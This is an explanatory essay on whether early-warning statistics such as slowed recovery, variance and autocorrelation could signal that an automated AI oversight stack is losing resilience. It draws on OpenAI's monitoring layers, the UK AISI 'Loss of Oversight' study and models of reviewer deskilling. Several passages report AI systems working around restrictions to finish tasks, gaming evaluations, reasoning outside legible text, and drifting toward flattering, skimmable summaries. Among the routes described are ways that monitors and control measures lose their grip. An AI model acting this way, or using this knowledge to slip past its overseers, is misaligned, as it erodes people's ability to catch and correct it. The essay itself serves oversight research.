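# Detecting when a self-correcting AI oversight system is losing resilience

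## What is a self-correcting oversight system, and what is its resilience?

AI oversight is the work of checking what AI systems do, detecting unwanted behaviour and intervening to stop it. Developers increasingly hand parts of this work to other AI models, because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own by running code or operating other software) take far more actions than people could read. Developers stack checks, hoping that one will catch what another misses, and use the failures they discover to repair the checks. An oversight system is self-correcting when it can find and repair faults, including its own, without outside help.

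A self-correcting oversight system might keep working well while its ability to cope with problems shrinks. Researchers who study lakes, animal populations and machines have a similar worry and have proposed statistical signs that may appear before an abrupt collapse, chiefly slower recovery from small disturbances and larger fluctuations. Whether the same signs could warn of fragile AI oversight depends first on what the oversight consists of and what losing resilience would mean for it.

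### One stack, from probe to person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), for example, describes how the company monitors agents used internally through a series of numbered layers. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. Layer 1 is a language model reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. Human responders come after these layers.

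A reviewing model works from a transcript. An earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to all the agent's inputs and actions and to its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that current models write while they work. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Suppose an agent told to tidy one folder deletes files in another. The reviewing model flags the transcript, a second model checks whether the instructions could have allowed the deletion, and a person decides whether to shut the agent down, restore the files or dismiss the alarm.

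Offline monitoring examines actions the agent has already taken, so in that example it can limit the damage and inform repairs, but it cannot prevent the first file deletion. Blocking safeguards act earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists them alongside monitoring and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments for testing a model.

Audits add another layer, and some take place before a model reaches users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed test suites, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to draw out bad behaviour. OpenAI also audits the monitors by running them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, checking current internal traffic, and having red teams (people who play the attacker) look for gaps. A simulated attack is a planted test in which someone inserts a known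 fault to see whether, and how quickly, the oversight catches it.

An oversight system can correct itself only if the failures it discovers lead to repairs. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a full example from that year. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not covered, in some cases working around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to keep following its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It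 then resumed limited access.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge, because OpenAI gave no counts for the replay and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour. But the correction loop clearly exists, and it was completed at least once. OpenAI's staff paused the model, rebuilt the tests and retrained it, so this counts as *self*-correction only if the staff are part of the system. Including them makes more sense here, since the human review queue is one of the system's layers.

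### Fast repairs and slow ones

The corrections in the 2026 episode work on two very different timescales. The new monitor can correct a single session by pausing it and asking the user to review it, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Rebuilding the evaluations and retraining the model meant suspending the whole deployment. Another case suggests how long larger corrections can take. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported a two-week halt in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models the company intended to deploy, while staff hardened the research environments and extended monitoring to cover more of them. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

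*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data, often over days or weeks, and leads to redesign or retraining. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, while a system designer watches for drift over many cases and eventually retrains the system. Each layer is a control loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the effects of the intervention feed into the next round of monitoring. Overseers also pass problems between layers. For example, a radiologist who keeps overriding the same error can report the pattern to the people able to fix it.

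Blocking an action stops one instance of a fault but leaves its cause in place. Until retraining removes the cause, the fast layer has to keep blocking the same fault, and a count of harmful outputs may stay flat even though the cause remains. An oversight stack like OpenAI's therefore has no single recovery time, since it might block an action within seconds but take two months to fix the underlying fault.

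### Working well and recovering well

Performance is how well the oversight system works now, measured for example by the share of bad actions it catches or how long a flagged case waits for review. Resilience is the system's ability to return to normal after a disturbance, such as a burst of alarms, a new model with unfamiliar behavior, or the departure of half the experienced reviewers.

Two oversight systems can perform equally well on ordinary days but recover from a shock at very different speeds. In a hypothetical example, two review teams each receive 100 flagged cases a day and clear them all by evening, so their queues look the same. The first team can review at most 102 cases a day, and the second can review 150. If an incident adds 200 cases to each queue, the second team can clear 50 extra cases a day and is back to normal in 4 days, while the first can clear only 2 extra a day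 and needs 100 days.

Speed of return is only one meaning of resilience, though, and the usual picture for separating it from the other is a ball in a valley. The ball's position stands for the state of the system, the valley floor for normal working, and a push for a disturbance. (It helps to imagine the valley full of syrup, so that the ball slides back without overshooting.) In the first sense, often called engineering resilience, the ball is resilient if it returns quickly after a small push, which it does when the sides are steep. Close to the floor, the ball's displacement *x* shrinks by a constant proportion in each unit of time:

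x(t) = x₀ e^(−λt)

Here x₀ is the initial size of the disturbance, λ is the recovery rate, and 1/λ is the recovery time. With λ at 0.5 per day, about 37% of the disturbance remains after 2 days. With λ at 0.05 per day, it takes 20 days to fall that far. The review queues above shrink by a fixed number of cases a day rather than a fixed proportion, so they have no single λ, but their spare capacity likewise determines how fast they recover.

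The second sense, which ecologists now call ecological resilience, is how hard a push the ball can take before it goes over the ridge into another valley. The ecologist C. S. Holling defined resilience in a similar way in 1973, as the persistence of systems and their ability to absorb disturbance while keeping the same internal relationships. This kind of resilience depends on how far away and how high the ridge is, and the slope at the bottom is a poor guide to either. A ball in a narrow, steep-sided dip rolls back quickly after a small push but escapes after a hard one, while a ball in a broad, nearly flat basin rolls back slowly but stays in after almost any push. An oversight stack could likewise clear routine alarms in minutes and still fail under one coordinated attack.

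The early-warning statistics measure how quickly a system recovers from a disturbance, but people fear losing its capacity to survive a large one. Near certain thresholds, recovery speed and this capacity decline together through critical slowing down. The case for using the statistics depends entirely on that link.

A critical transition is an abrupt shift to another state after conditions pass a threshold. In the ball-and-valley picture, the landscape slowly changes shape until the valley disappears and the ball rolls into a different one, without being pushed harder than usual. The textbook version is the fold bifurcation (also called a saddle-node), in which a stable state (the valley floor) and an unstable one (the ridge top) approach each other, meet and vanish. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early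 warnings*, a study of honeybee colonies, note that some writers use "critical transition" only for the fold, while "regime shift" covers any abrupt change between states. That includes a change caused by a single large shock, which pushes the ball over the ridge without altering the valley.

Folds can also bring hysteresis, which means that restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. The ball now sits in a second valley and stays there even after the first one reopens. Suppose that once the invented review team's backlog reaches 500 cases, rushed reviewers start sending work back for a second look, and the team's capacity drops from 102 cases a day to 90. If arrivals climb to 112 a day, the backlog grows by 10 a day and reaches 500 after 50 days. Arrivals then fall back to 100, which the team could handle before. The backlog keeps growing because the team now clears only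 90 a day, and it will not shrink until arrivals fall below 90. This invented example illustrates the definition and is not evidence that real review queues behave this way.

### The foundations that may erode

There is better evidence that oversight is weakening more generally. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, published *Loss of Oversight*, an assessment by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, NGOs and academia, a literature review, and the team's own analysis. It concludes that current oversight depends on properties that today's models happen to have, and that many of these will probably erode unless somebody intervenes. It identifies more than twenty distinct pathways by which that could happen. The likelihoods given for these pathways are the team's judgements,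 with "likely" meaning a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research.

Jordan Taylor, the lead author, gave a personal view on the forum LessWrong that overseers can now usually catch AIs that deliberately misbehave, and called the general state of oversight "Not great, not terrible". But the AISI team considers the chain of thought, currently the most informative signal a monitor has, to be under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight and is adequate only where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour to suit, already threatens the validity of some audits. Future agents may store memories as vectors of numbers instead of text, or keep updating their own weights between sessions, and either change would remove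 information that overseers can now read.

Two possible replacements are white-box methods, which examine a model's internal representations, and training models to be more honest and forthcoming. Simple white-box probes have started to enter production use, but the more advanced techniques remain experimental, and the training is at an even earlier stage. The AISI team does not think either is mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

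In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, compared with previous models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra performs part of its reasoning outside natural language, through a design known as recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the company had limited its use of the design to keep the reasoning legible. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the drop comes from the architecture. Because the drop was measured, it is stronger evidence for this pathway than an expert's forecast.

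It also bears on the question of whether "latent" reasoning, which happens entirely inside a model's internal state, will replace reasoning in text, which divided the interviewees. UK AISI's companion article, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, sets out three more disagreements. Experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with the power to block or roll back suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. They also disagreed about how well a model's behavior in honeypots, staged scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, predicts its behavior elsewhere, and about whether a model trained to support oversight would keep doing so in real use. The decay of the chain of thought is more worrying to someone who doubts action monitoring, because they will see oversight losing its main support.

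UK AISI's recommendation most relevant to resilience is to track the properties that oversight relies on, report when they shift, and forecast whether they will last. These properties include how much a model can work out without writing anything down and how well it can evade monitors. Developers do not routinely track many of them, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. UK AISI also advises developers to keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training, as an independent check, and to use a varied set of techniques. Taylor would like researchers to find out which monitoring methods are likely to fail at the same time for the same reasons. This matters for a stack of oversight layers because four layers that share a weakness may withstand no larger a disturbance than one.

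All of this describes erosion, but it does not show that the erosion ends in a tipping point. Most of the pathways would look the same if monitors caught a little less with each generation of models and never crossed a threshold. UK AISI warns that the pressures could compound, but compounding can speed up a decline without creating a tipping point. A smooth decline could be just as dangerous, but statistics designed around thresholds would be unsuited to detecting it, so it would make more sense to measure the decline directly.

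### Three tests

The honeybee study has a good way to divide what remains. Proverbio and colleagues asked whether the temperature inside a hive could be used to predict that the colony was about to collapse, and they split the problem into three requirements that other work often doesn't separate.

Dynamical plausibility means that the system can undergo the kind of transition that slower recovery is supposed to precede. To show this for oversight, someone would have to identify a mechanism that gives the stack two stable states, or at least a threshold at which its normal state stops being stable. The imaginary review team has such a mechanism only because its numbers were chosen to produce one.

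Detectability is whether the signal can be recovered from the available measurements. It depends on how often people sample, how noisy the data are, how long the record runs and how closely the measured quantity follows the one that matters. The number of alarms a monitor raises may be an imperfect proxy for the health of oversight, just as a hive's temperature is for the strength of the colony. A developer that replaces its models every few months will also struggle to collect a long record of any one system.

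An indicator has predictive utility if it gives specific enough and early enough information about a coming failure, beyond what can be learned from ordinary changes in the system's condition. It can rise as the theory predicts and still lack predictive utility if it rises just as often in systems that survive. This is roughly what happened with the bees, where the expected trends appeared in the temperature records but were poor at separating the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived.

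## Why does recovery slow down before a tipping point?

The link between slow recovery and coming collapse is mathematical, and a small invented model is enough to derive it. Suppose an oversight system has a backlog of *x* uncorrected faults. New faults arrive at a rate *p*, and reviewers correct them at the rate x/(1 + x²), so the backlog changes at the rate

dx/dt = p − x/(1 + x²)

The units are arbitrary, but *x* can be read as hundreds of faults and time as days. While the backlog is small, reviewers correct more faults when there are more to find. Their output peaks at 0.5, when *x* reaches 1. Beyond that, every extra fault lowers the number they correct, perhaps because they spend their time sorting cases instead of closing them. The model is meant to illustrate the mathematics, and its numbers do not come from any real system.

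The backlog holds steady when arrivals equal corrections. Setting dx/dt to zero gives px² − x + p = 0, which has two solutions:

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4p²)) / 2p

At p = 0.40, the two equilibrium backlogs are 0.5 and 2. The lower one is stable. If a few extra faults turn up, reviewers correct faults faster than new ones arrive, and the backlog shrinks back to 0.5. The upper one is the point of no return, the ridge top in the ball-and-valley picture. If the backlog rises slightly above 2, corrections fall short of arrivals, so the backlog grows, which slows corrections further. The model has no equilibrium above 2, so the backlog keeps growing.

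As *p* rises, the two solutions move towards each other until they meet at x = 1 when p = 0.5, in a fold bifurcation. Above 0.5 there is no solution, because faults arrive faster than the reviewers can correct them even at their maximum rate.

### The flat top of the hump

On a graph of the correction rate against the backlog, the curve rises to a peak at x = 1 and then falls. The arrival rate is a horizontal line that crosses the curve twice, at the stable backlog on the way up and at the point of no return on the way down.

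Now let *y* be a small gap between the actual backlog and the stable one. Over a short enough stretch the hump is nearly a straight line, so an extra *y* of backlog raises the correction rate by *y* times the slope of the hump, while arrivals stay the same. The gap therefore closes at the rate

dy/dt = −λy, with λ = (1 − x²)/(1 + x²)²

where λ is the slope at the stable backlog. Solving this gives the exponential decay described earlier, y(t) = y₀e^(−λt). In this model, then, the recovery rate is the amount of extra correction that each extra fault brings about.

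At *p* = 0.30, the line crosses the hump low on its steep side, and the recovery rate λ is 0.72. Raising *p* lifts the line and moves the crossing up to where the hump is flatter, so λ falls to 0.48 at *p* = 0.40 and 0.18 at *p* = 0.48. A disturbance takes about 3 days to shrink by 90% at *p* = 0.30, but about 13 days at *p* = 0.48. At the top of the hump the slope is zero, so extra faults bring no extra correction and the backlog doesn't return to its previous level.

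At each of these three settings, the reviewers still correct as many faults as arrive, on average. The stable backlog grows from 0.33 to 0.75, but someone who watched only the number of corrections per day would just see the team handling more work.

The recovery rate λ falls unevenly, with much of the slowing coming close to the threshold. Going from p = 0.30 to 0.40 covers half the distance to the threshold but lowers λ by only a third. Close to the threshold, λ is roughly √(0.5 − p), so it halves when the remaining distance shrinks to a quarter. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) gives the same square-root law for the standard mathematical form of a fold.

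The system's capacity to survive a large disturbance falls as well. The gap between the stable backlog and the point of no return is 2.67 at p = 0.30, 1.5 at p = 0.40 and 0.58 at p = 0.48. The method relies on these two kinds of resilience falling together. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) works through an even simpler model in which the recovery rate is exactly proportional to this gap. It reports that in more realistic models the two still fall together and the relation is often nearly linear. This link holds for one system approaching one threshold and doesn't justify comparing two different systems.

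### Wissel's rule

None of this depends on the particular hump. In *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates*, van Nes and Scheffer (2007) credit Wissel with proving in 1984 that the recovery rate falls to zero at such thresholds in every model built from continuous differential equations. They explain that on one side of the threshold, the system returns to its resting state after a small push, so the recovery rate is positive. At the threshold, where stability is about to be lost, the resting state neither attracts nor repels, so the rate is zero. If the rate changes continuously between the two, it has to pass through all the small values in between.

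Physicists had encountered the effect earlier. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review by Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), traces it to Van Hove's work on magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, and to Landau and Khalatnikov's equations for how such materials return to equilibrium. Wissel extended the idea to systems with a few variables, such as a harvested population.

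The proof also applies to changes other than collapse. Van Nes and Scheffer point out that recovery slows before a system starts to oscillate, and even before a threshold at which it merely becomes more sensitive to outside conditions. A falling λ is therefore evidence that the present state is becoming less stable, but it doesn't show which of these changes will follow.

### What small shocks reveal

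The most direct way to measure λ is to push the system slightly and time its return. For oversight, the push could be a planted test. Scheffer and colleagues note that such pushes can be small enough to pose no danger, but repeated testing would be impractical or impossible for most natural systems. They suggest using the disturbances that occur anyway.

In the model, faults do not really arrive at a perfectly steady rate. Some days bring more and some fewer. Adding random shocks of strength σ to the equation for *y* gives

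dy = −λy dt + σ dW

where dW stands for a fresh random push at each instant, independent of all the earlier ones. The backlog now wanders around its stable value. Two properties of this wandering depend on λ.

The first is the variance, the average squared distance from the stable value. In a short time dt, correction shrinks *y* by a fraction λ dt, which shrinks its square by about 2λ dt. Meanwhile the shocks add σ² dt. The variance *V* settles where the two effects balance, at 2λV = σ², or

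V = σ²/(2λ)

When recovery is slow, old shocks are still present as new ones arrive, and they pile up.

Slow recovery also lengthens the system's memory. After an interval Δt, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of today's deviation remains, and everything else is new shocks that have nothing to do with today. The correlation between each measurement and the one before it, called the lag-1 autocorrelation or AC1, is therefore

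AC1 = e^(−λΔt)

As λ falls to zero, AC1 rises to 1. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for AC1 in the same way and also solves it for λ, giving the estimate −ln(AC1)/Δt. For example, a daily AC1 of 0.84 implies a recovery rate of about 0.17 per day. Scheffer and colleagues use a version in which one shock arrives per measurement interval. Their variance formula, σ²/(1 − AC1²), has a different form but also grows without limit as AC1 approaches 1.

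For the backlog model, the formulas give these values:

| Arrival rate *p* | Stable backlog | Point of no return | λ | Recovery time 1/λ | AC1 (Δt = 1) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.69σ² |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 0.62 | 1.04σ² |
| 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 0.84 | 2.79σ² |

Unlike AC1, variance depends on the strength of the shocks. If σ doubles while *p* stays at 0.30, AC1 stays at 0.49, but the variance quadruples to 2.78 times the original σ², almost exactly what it would be at *p* = 0.48 with ordinary shocks. Someone tracking variance alone could not tell a month of strong shocks from a system near its limit. AC1 also has a fixed ceiling of 1, which is one reason van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, prefer it for monitoring machines.

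AC1 depends on the sampling interval. If the backlog is measured every 10 days instead of every day, AC1 is practically zero at p = 0.30 and only 0.17 at p = 0.48, because most disturbances die away between measurements. With ten measurements a day, it starts at 0.93 and has almost no room to rise. An AC1 value is therefore hard to interpret without its sampling interval.

### Where the formulas stop working

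In the formulas, variance becomes infinite at the threshold, but no real system gets that far. In the backlog model with σ = 0.1 and p = 0.30, the point of no return is about 32 standard deviations (the square root of the variance) above the stable backlog, and chance will practically never carry the backlog there. At p = 0.48 it is only 3.5 standard deviations above, so a run of bad days could be enough. Scheffer and colleagues note that, in general, shocks will often trigger the transition well before the threshold, so a rising indicator can warn of a transition but can't show when it will happen.

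Du Plessis and colleagues list four assumptions behind the method and criticize its users for not always stating them. First, the system must drift slowly through a threshold at which a stable state loses its stability. Second, the shocks must be simple, and small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold. Third, estimating λ requires enough good measurements, taken often enough. Fourth, the system must be in the region where the standard mathematical form of the threshold applies, and conditions must keep changing slowly in a consistent direction. Because of the first assumption, the method does not cover some failures, since a single huge shock or a very fast change in conditions can bring a system down without any slowing.

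Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen express part of this as a ranking of timescales, in which the shocks must be much faster than the recovery and the recovery much faster than the drift in conditions. Recovery slows near the threshold, so the second condition gets harder to meet when it matters most. In the backlog model at *p* = 0.48, recovery takes 5.6 days, so *p* would have to rise slowly, over many weeks, for the variance to keep pace with its predicted value.

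### Lopsided, flickering and reddening records

Researchers have proposed other warning signs besides variance and AC1, such as *skewness*, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are. In the backlog model, correction weakens above the stable value and strengthens below it, so the backlog lingers longer on the high side. This asymmetry comes from the ridge approaching on one side of the valley, not from slower recovery. Skewness can therefore rise or fall before a collapse, depending on which side the ridge is on.

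*Flickering* occurs when shocks are strong enough to push the system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the second. The backlog model cannot flicker because it has only one stable state. Flickering is less of a forecast than the other signs, since the system has already begun to change states when it appears.

As recovery slows, slow fluctuations account for a growing share of the variation in a record. This is called *spectral reddening* because red light is at the low-frequency end of the visible spectrum. It reflects the same lengthening memory that AC1 measures, but AC1 compares only neighbouring measurements, while the full spectrum covers all timescales.

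### From a record to an indicator

In a 2009 review, Scheffer and colleagues brought these ideas together for a wide audience, with examples from climate, ecosystems, epilepsy, asthma and finance. One of their main examples was an earlier analysis that had found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. They also warned that results depended on how analysts filtered their data, and called for reliable statistical procedures.

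Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, responded with a step-by-step procedure and published computer code. They demonstrated it on simulated data to be certain that a transition had taken place. In their main example, grazing on a plant population increases over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapses at about step 970. They analyze only the data from before the collapse.

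#### Choosing and preparing the measurements

The choice of measurement can affect how early the warning appears. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analyse measurements that mix the variable losing stability with others that are not. The warning eventually appears if the measurement contains some trace of the critical variable, but fluctuations in the stable variables can hide it until the threshold is very near. In the backlog model, suppose the only available figure is a count of alarms, which follows the backlog but adds unrelated fluctuations with a constant variance of 5σ². Between p = 0.30 and 0.48, the variance of the backlog quadruples, while the variance of the alarm count rises by only 37%, from 5.69σ² to 7.79σ².

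AC1 needs measurements at regular intervals. Filling gaps by interpolation can create false correlation, because each added point is calculated from its neighbours. Dakos and colleagues also observe that many monitoring schemes deliberately space out their samples to avoid correlation between them, which removes the correlation AC1 is meant to measure.

#### Detrending

The formulas describe fluctuations around a resting value, but that value moves as conditions change. In the backlog model it climbs from 0.33 to 0.75. If it climbs steadily, the climb alone adds a variance of about 0.014 to a record that covers all of it. That is twice the variance of the real fluctuations at p = 0.30 when σ is 0.1. The climb would also make neighbouring measurements more alike, which would inflate AC1.

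Detrending subtracts an estimate of this slow movement from the record. Dakos and colleagues estimate it with Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each point with a weighted average of the points around it, giving the nearest points the most weight. They set the bandwidth, which controls how far the averaging reaches, to 10% of the record's length.

If the bandwidth is too wide, some of the drift stays in the data, and if it is too narrow, the smoothed curve follows the fluctuations, so subtracting it removes the signal. This affects slow fluctuations the most, and those are the ones that should grow as recovery slows. With the narrowest bandwidths Dakos and colleagues tried, the standard deviation in their example appeared to fall as the collapse approached.

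#### The sliding window

Analysts check whether an indicator is changing by calculating it repeatedly over a window that slides along the record. Dakos and colleagues set the window to half the length of the data, 485 points, and moved it forward one point at a time.

A short window tracks recent changes but gives noisy estimates. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 measurements per window for variance or autocorrelation. A longer window gives steadier estimates but mixes old conditions with new ones, which can blur a late rise in either measure. A common default is a window half the length of the record, but this leaves room for only two windows that do not overlap, so nearly all the points on the resulting curve share most of their data.

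The choice of window length can even reverse the result. In the experiment reported in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, researchers sampled populations every three days while raising the temperature in steps. The indicators behaved somewhat alike over six-day and fifteen-day windows, but over thirty-day windows they often fell with time, which the researchers took as a sign that those results were unreliable. *Probabilistic multivariate early warning signals* (2022) describes a similar sensitivity in simulated data, where some window and detrending settings produced false alarms or misses. Methods that combined autocorrelation across several variables were much less affected.

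For this reason, Dakos and colleagues repeat the calculation over a range of settings, with windows from 25% to 75% of the record and many bandwidths. In their example, AC1 rose under every combination. A result that passes this check is at least not an accident of the settings, but their example was close to ideal because it used a simulated record of nearly a thousand evenly spaced points. Engineers can choose settings for machine controllers in a more principled way, because they know how fast the equipment should respond.

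#### Kendall's τ

The sliding window turns the record into a curve, and Kendall's τ is the usual measure of how consistently that curve rises. It is the share of all pairs of points in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which the later value is lower. If four successive windows give AC1 values of 0.49, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.62, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A curve that always rises has a τ of 1, and a curve with no trend has a τ near 0. In the grazing example, τ for AC1 was 0.94 after detrending.

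Because τ uses only the order of the values, one extreme measurement cannot dominate it, but τ also ignores how steeply the curve rises. The theory predicts that the rise steepens as the tipping point approaches. In the backlog model, variance increases by 0.35σ² as *p* goes from 0.30 to 0.40, and then by 1.75σ² as *p* goes from 0.40 to 0.48. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) criticizes τ for ignoring this steepening and tests for it instead. In its simulations, this test could often detect the steepening before the tipping point.

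A bigger problem is that τ can be high by chance. For 50 independent values with no trend, the standard formula gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a τ of 0.3 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But values from overlapping windows are far from independent. Successive windows contain nearly the same data, so once the curve happens to drift upwards, it tends to stay up for a while.

Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured the effect with 400 simulated records of a grazed population under constant conditions, so any trend was due to chance. Large values of τ became more common as the window grew. A τ that exceeded 90% of the chance values when the window was 5% of the record exceeded only 60% of them when the window was half the record. Published values of τ from studies with different windows are therefore not comparable. Chen and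 colleagues recommend using smaller windows where there are enough data, along with a trend test that corrects for the overlap.

#### Comparison with records that have no transition

A system that is not approaching a tipping point can also produce a high τ by chance. To estimate how often this happens, Dakos and colleagues fit a simple statistical model to the detrended data, in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier shocks according to fixed rules. They use the model to generate 1,000 artificial records of the same length, run each through the same windows, and count how many reach a τ at least as high as the real one.

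In the grazing example, at most 1 in 1,000 artificial records matched the rise in AC1. The rise in standard deviation was less convincing, since 7% of the records matched it, and the trend in skewness was indistinguishable from chance. All three trends came from a single simulated collapse whose cause the researchers knew, and even there only the rise in AC1 was clear.

A low percentage in this test means that a system with fixed, linear rules would rarely produce such a trend. It does not give the probability of a transition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% result, which does not mean that a transition is 99.9% likely. Many systems break those rules without being near a tipping point, for instance when their shocks are getting stronger.

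Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, proposed a more demanding comparison. They fitted two models containing a fold to the same record, one with fixed conditions and one with conditions drifting towards the threshold. They then simulated 500 records from each model and calculated τ for each record. For the backlog model, this would mean comparing 500 histories with *p* held at 0.30 against 500 in which it climbs towards 0.5. Their data included a laboratory population of water fleas driven towards collapse and a climate record that earlier work had presented as a success for the method. The two sets of τ values overlapped so much that τ alone would often fail to distinguish a stable system from one heading for collapse. Comparing how well each model fitted the whole record distinguished them better, especially when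 the analyst could tolerate few false alarms, but that requires a plausible model of how the system might fail.

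## Can automated oversight reach a tipping point?

Slower recovery is a warning sign of collapse only if there is a threshold to cross, and oversight could weaken for years without reaching one. A threshold requires sufficiently strong feedback, in which one failure causes further failures.

An invented example shows how strong the feedback has to be. Suppose tired reviewers miss 10 more bad actions than usual this month, and those misses lead to 5 more next month and 2.5 the month after. The extra misses add up to 20 and die out. If every 10 misses led to 9 more, they would add up to 100, and the monthly excess would take 22 months instead of 4 to fall below a tenth of its starting size. If every 10 led to another 10, the excess would never fade. A feedback can therefore do a lot of damage without creating a tipping point. The system nears a tipping point as the ratio of each month's extra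 misses to the previous month's nears one, which amounts to the recovery rate λ nearing zero.

Researchers have proposed several feedbacks that could do this to AI oversight. No study appears to have measured the ratio for any of them in a working oversight system, but researchers have measured some of the parts and modeled others mathematically.

### Careless approvals

AI agents often stop to ask their users for permission, and users who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* how this inattention could reinforce itself. Developers use approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train the next version on them. But a tired user approves whatever looks fine at a glance, so the training rewards confident summaries, plans that are easy to skim and fewer interruptions. The next version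 then gives users even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for this loop but don't demonstrate it. They call it a "potential" feedback and cite evidence for some of its links, such as studies in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. Nobody seems to have followed a model through several rounds of such training to see whether scrutiny falls each time. The loop also depends on developers taking approvals at face value. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight was, which would weaken the loop even if users stayed tired.

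### Losing the skill to review

There is better evidence that people lose skills they hand over to machines. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects several measurements. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than other students on exams without it. After 12 weeks of colonoscopies with AI assistance, experienced doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths at a 21% lower rate than before. None of these people were overseeing AI agents, but a reviewer who can no longer do a task will probably struggle to spot mistakes in it.

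The damage could also reach future reviewers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that experts acquire their judgement through years of routine junior work, which companies automate first. In their economic model, a fixed amount of human oversight maintains alignment only while the gap between AI's abilities and people's ability to check them stays below a limit. Above that limit, alignment decays. This theoretical result does not by itself imply an abrupt collapse.

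Park and colleagues do model an abrupt collapse. They describe human skill *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the equation

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where *D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI. The first term is learning at rate α, which requires practice and goes faster for people who already have some skill. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets complete beginners learn. The second term is forgetting, at rate β. A second equation makes delegation grow when the AI's capability *K* exceeds human skill, and when other people are delegating too.

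When *K* is below 1, this system has two stable states. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they delegate everything and have no skill left. As *K* rises to 1, the threshold between these states moves up to the skilled state, which then becomes unstable. Near the skilled state, a small increase in delegation dies away at the rate γ(1 − K), where γ measures how strongly people respond to the gap between their ability and the AI's. Recovery at K = 0.9 is therefore five times slower than at K = 0.5. Early-warning indicators are meant to detect this kind of slowing, and Park and colleagues suggest looking for it in measurements of skill.

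In simulations of 100 people, the collapse comes before *K* reaches 1 because random variation pushes individuals over the ridge early. Average skill stays above 0.80 while *K* is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. Making people do a fifth of their work without AI raises average skill at *K* = 0.90 to 0.31.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this threshold is weak. They fitted the forgetting rates to real data, but the threshold itself comes from the form of the equations. They also fitted the model to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things changed in those schools over two decades. GPT-4 had already passed the threshold of about 0.85 in March 2023, according to the paper's benchmark comparison, so measurements of people's skills could start to test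 the prediction now, although some skills decay over decades.

The paper's claim that the loss of skill is nearly irreversible looks too strong even on its own assumptions. It gives the timescale for relearning as 1/(αε), or 100/α. But relearning speeds up as skill returns, and under the model's equation, people who stop delegating completely are back to half of full skill after only 4.6/α. With the rates fitted to the school scores, regaining half the skill takes about twice as long as losing half. The bigger obstacle to recovery in the model is that people keep delegating as long as the AI is better than they are.

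### Monitors that miss the same things

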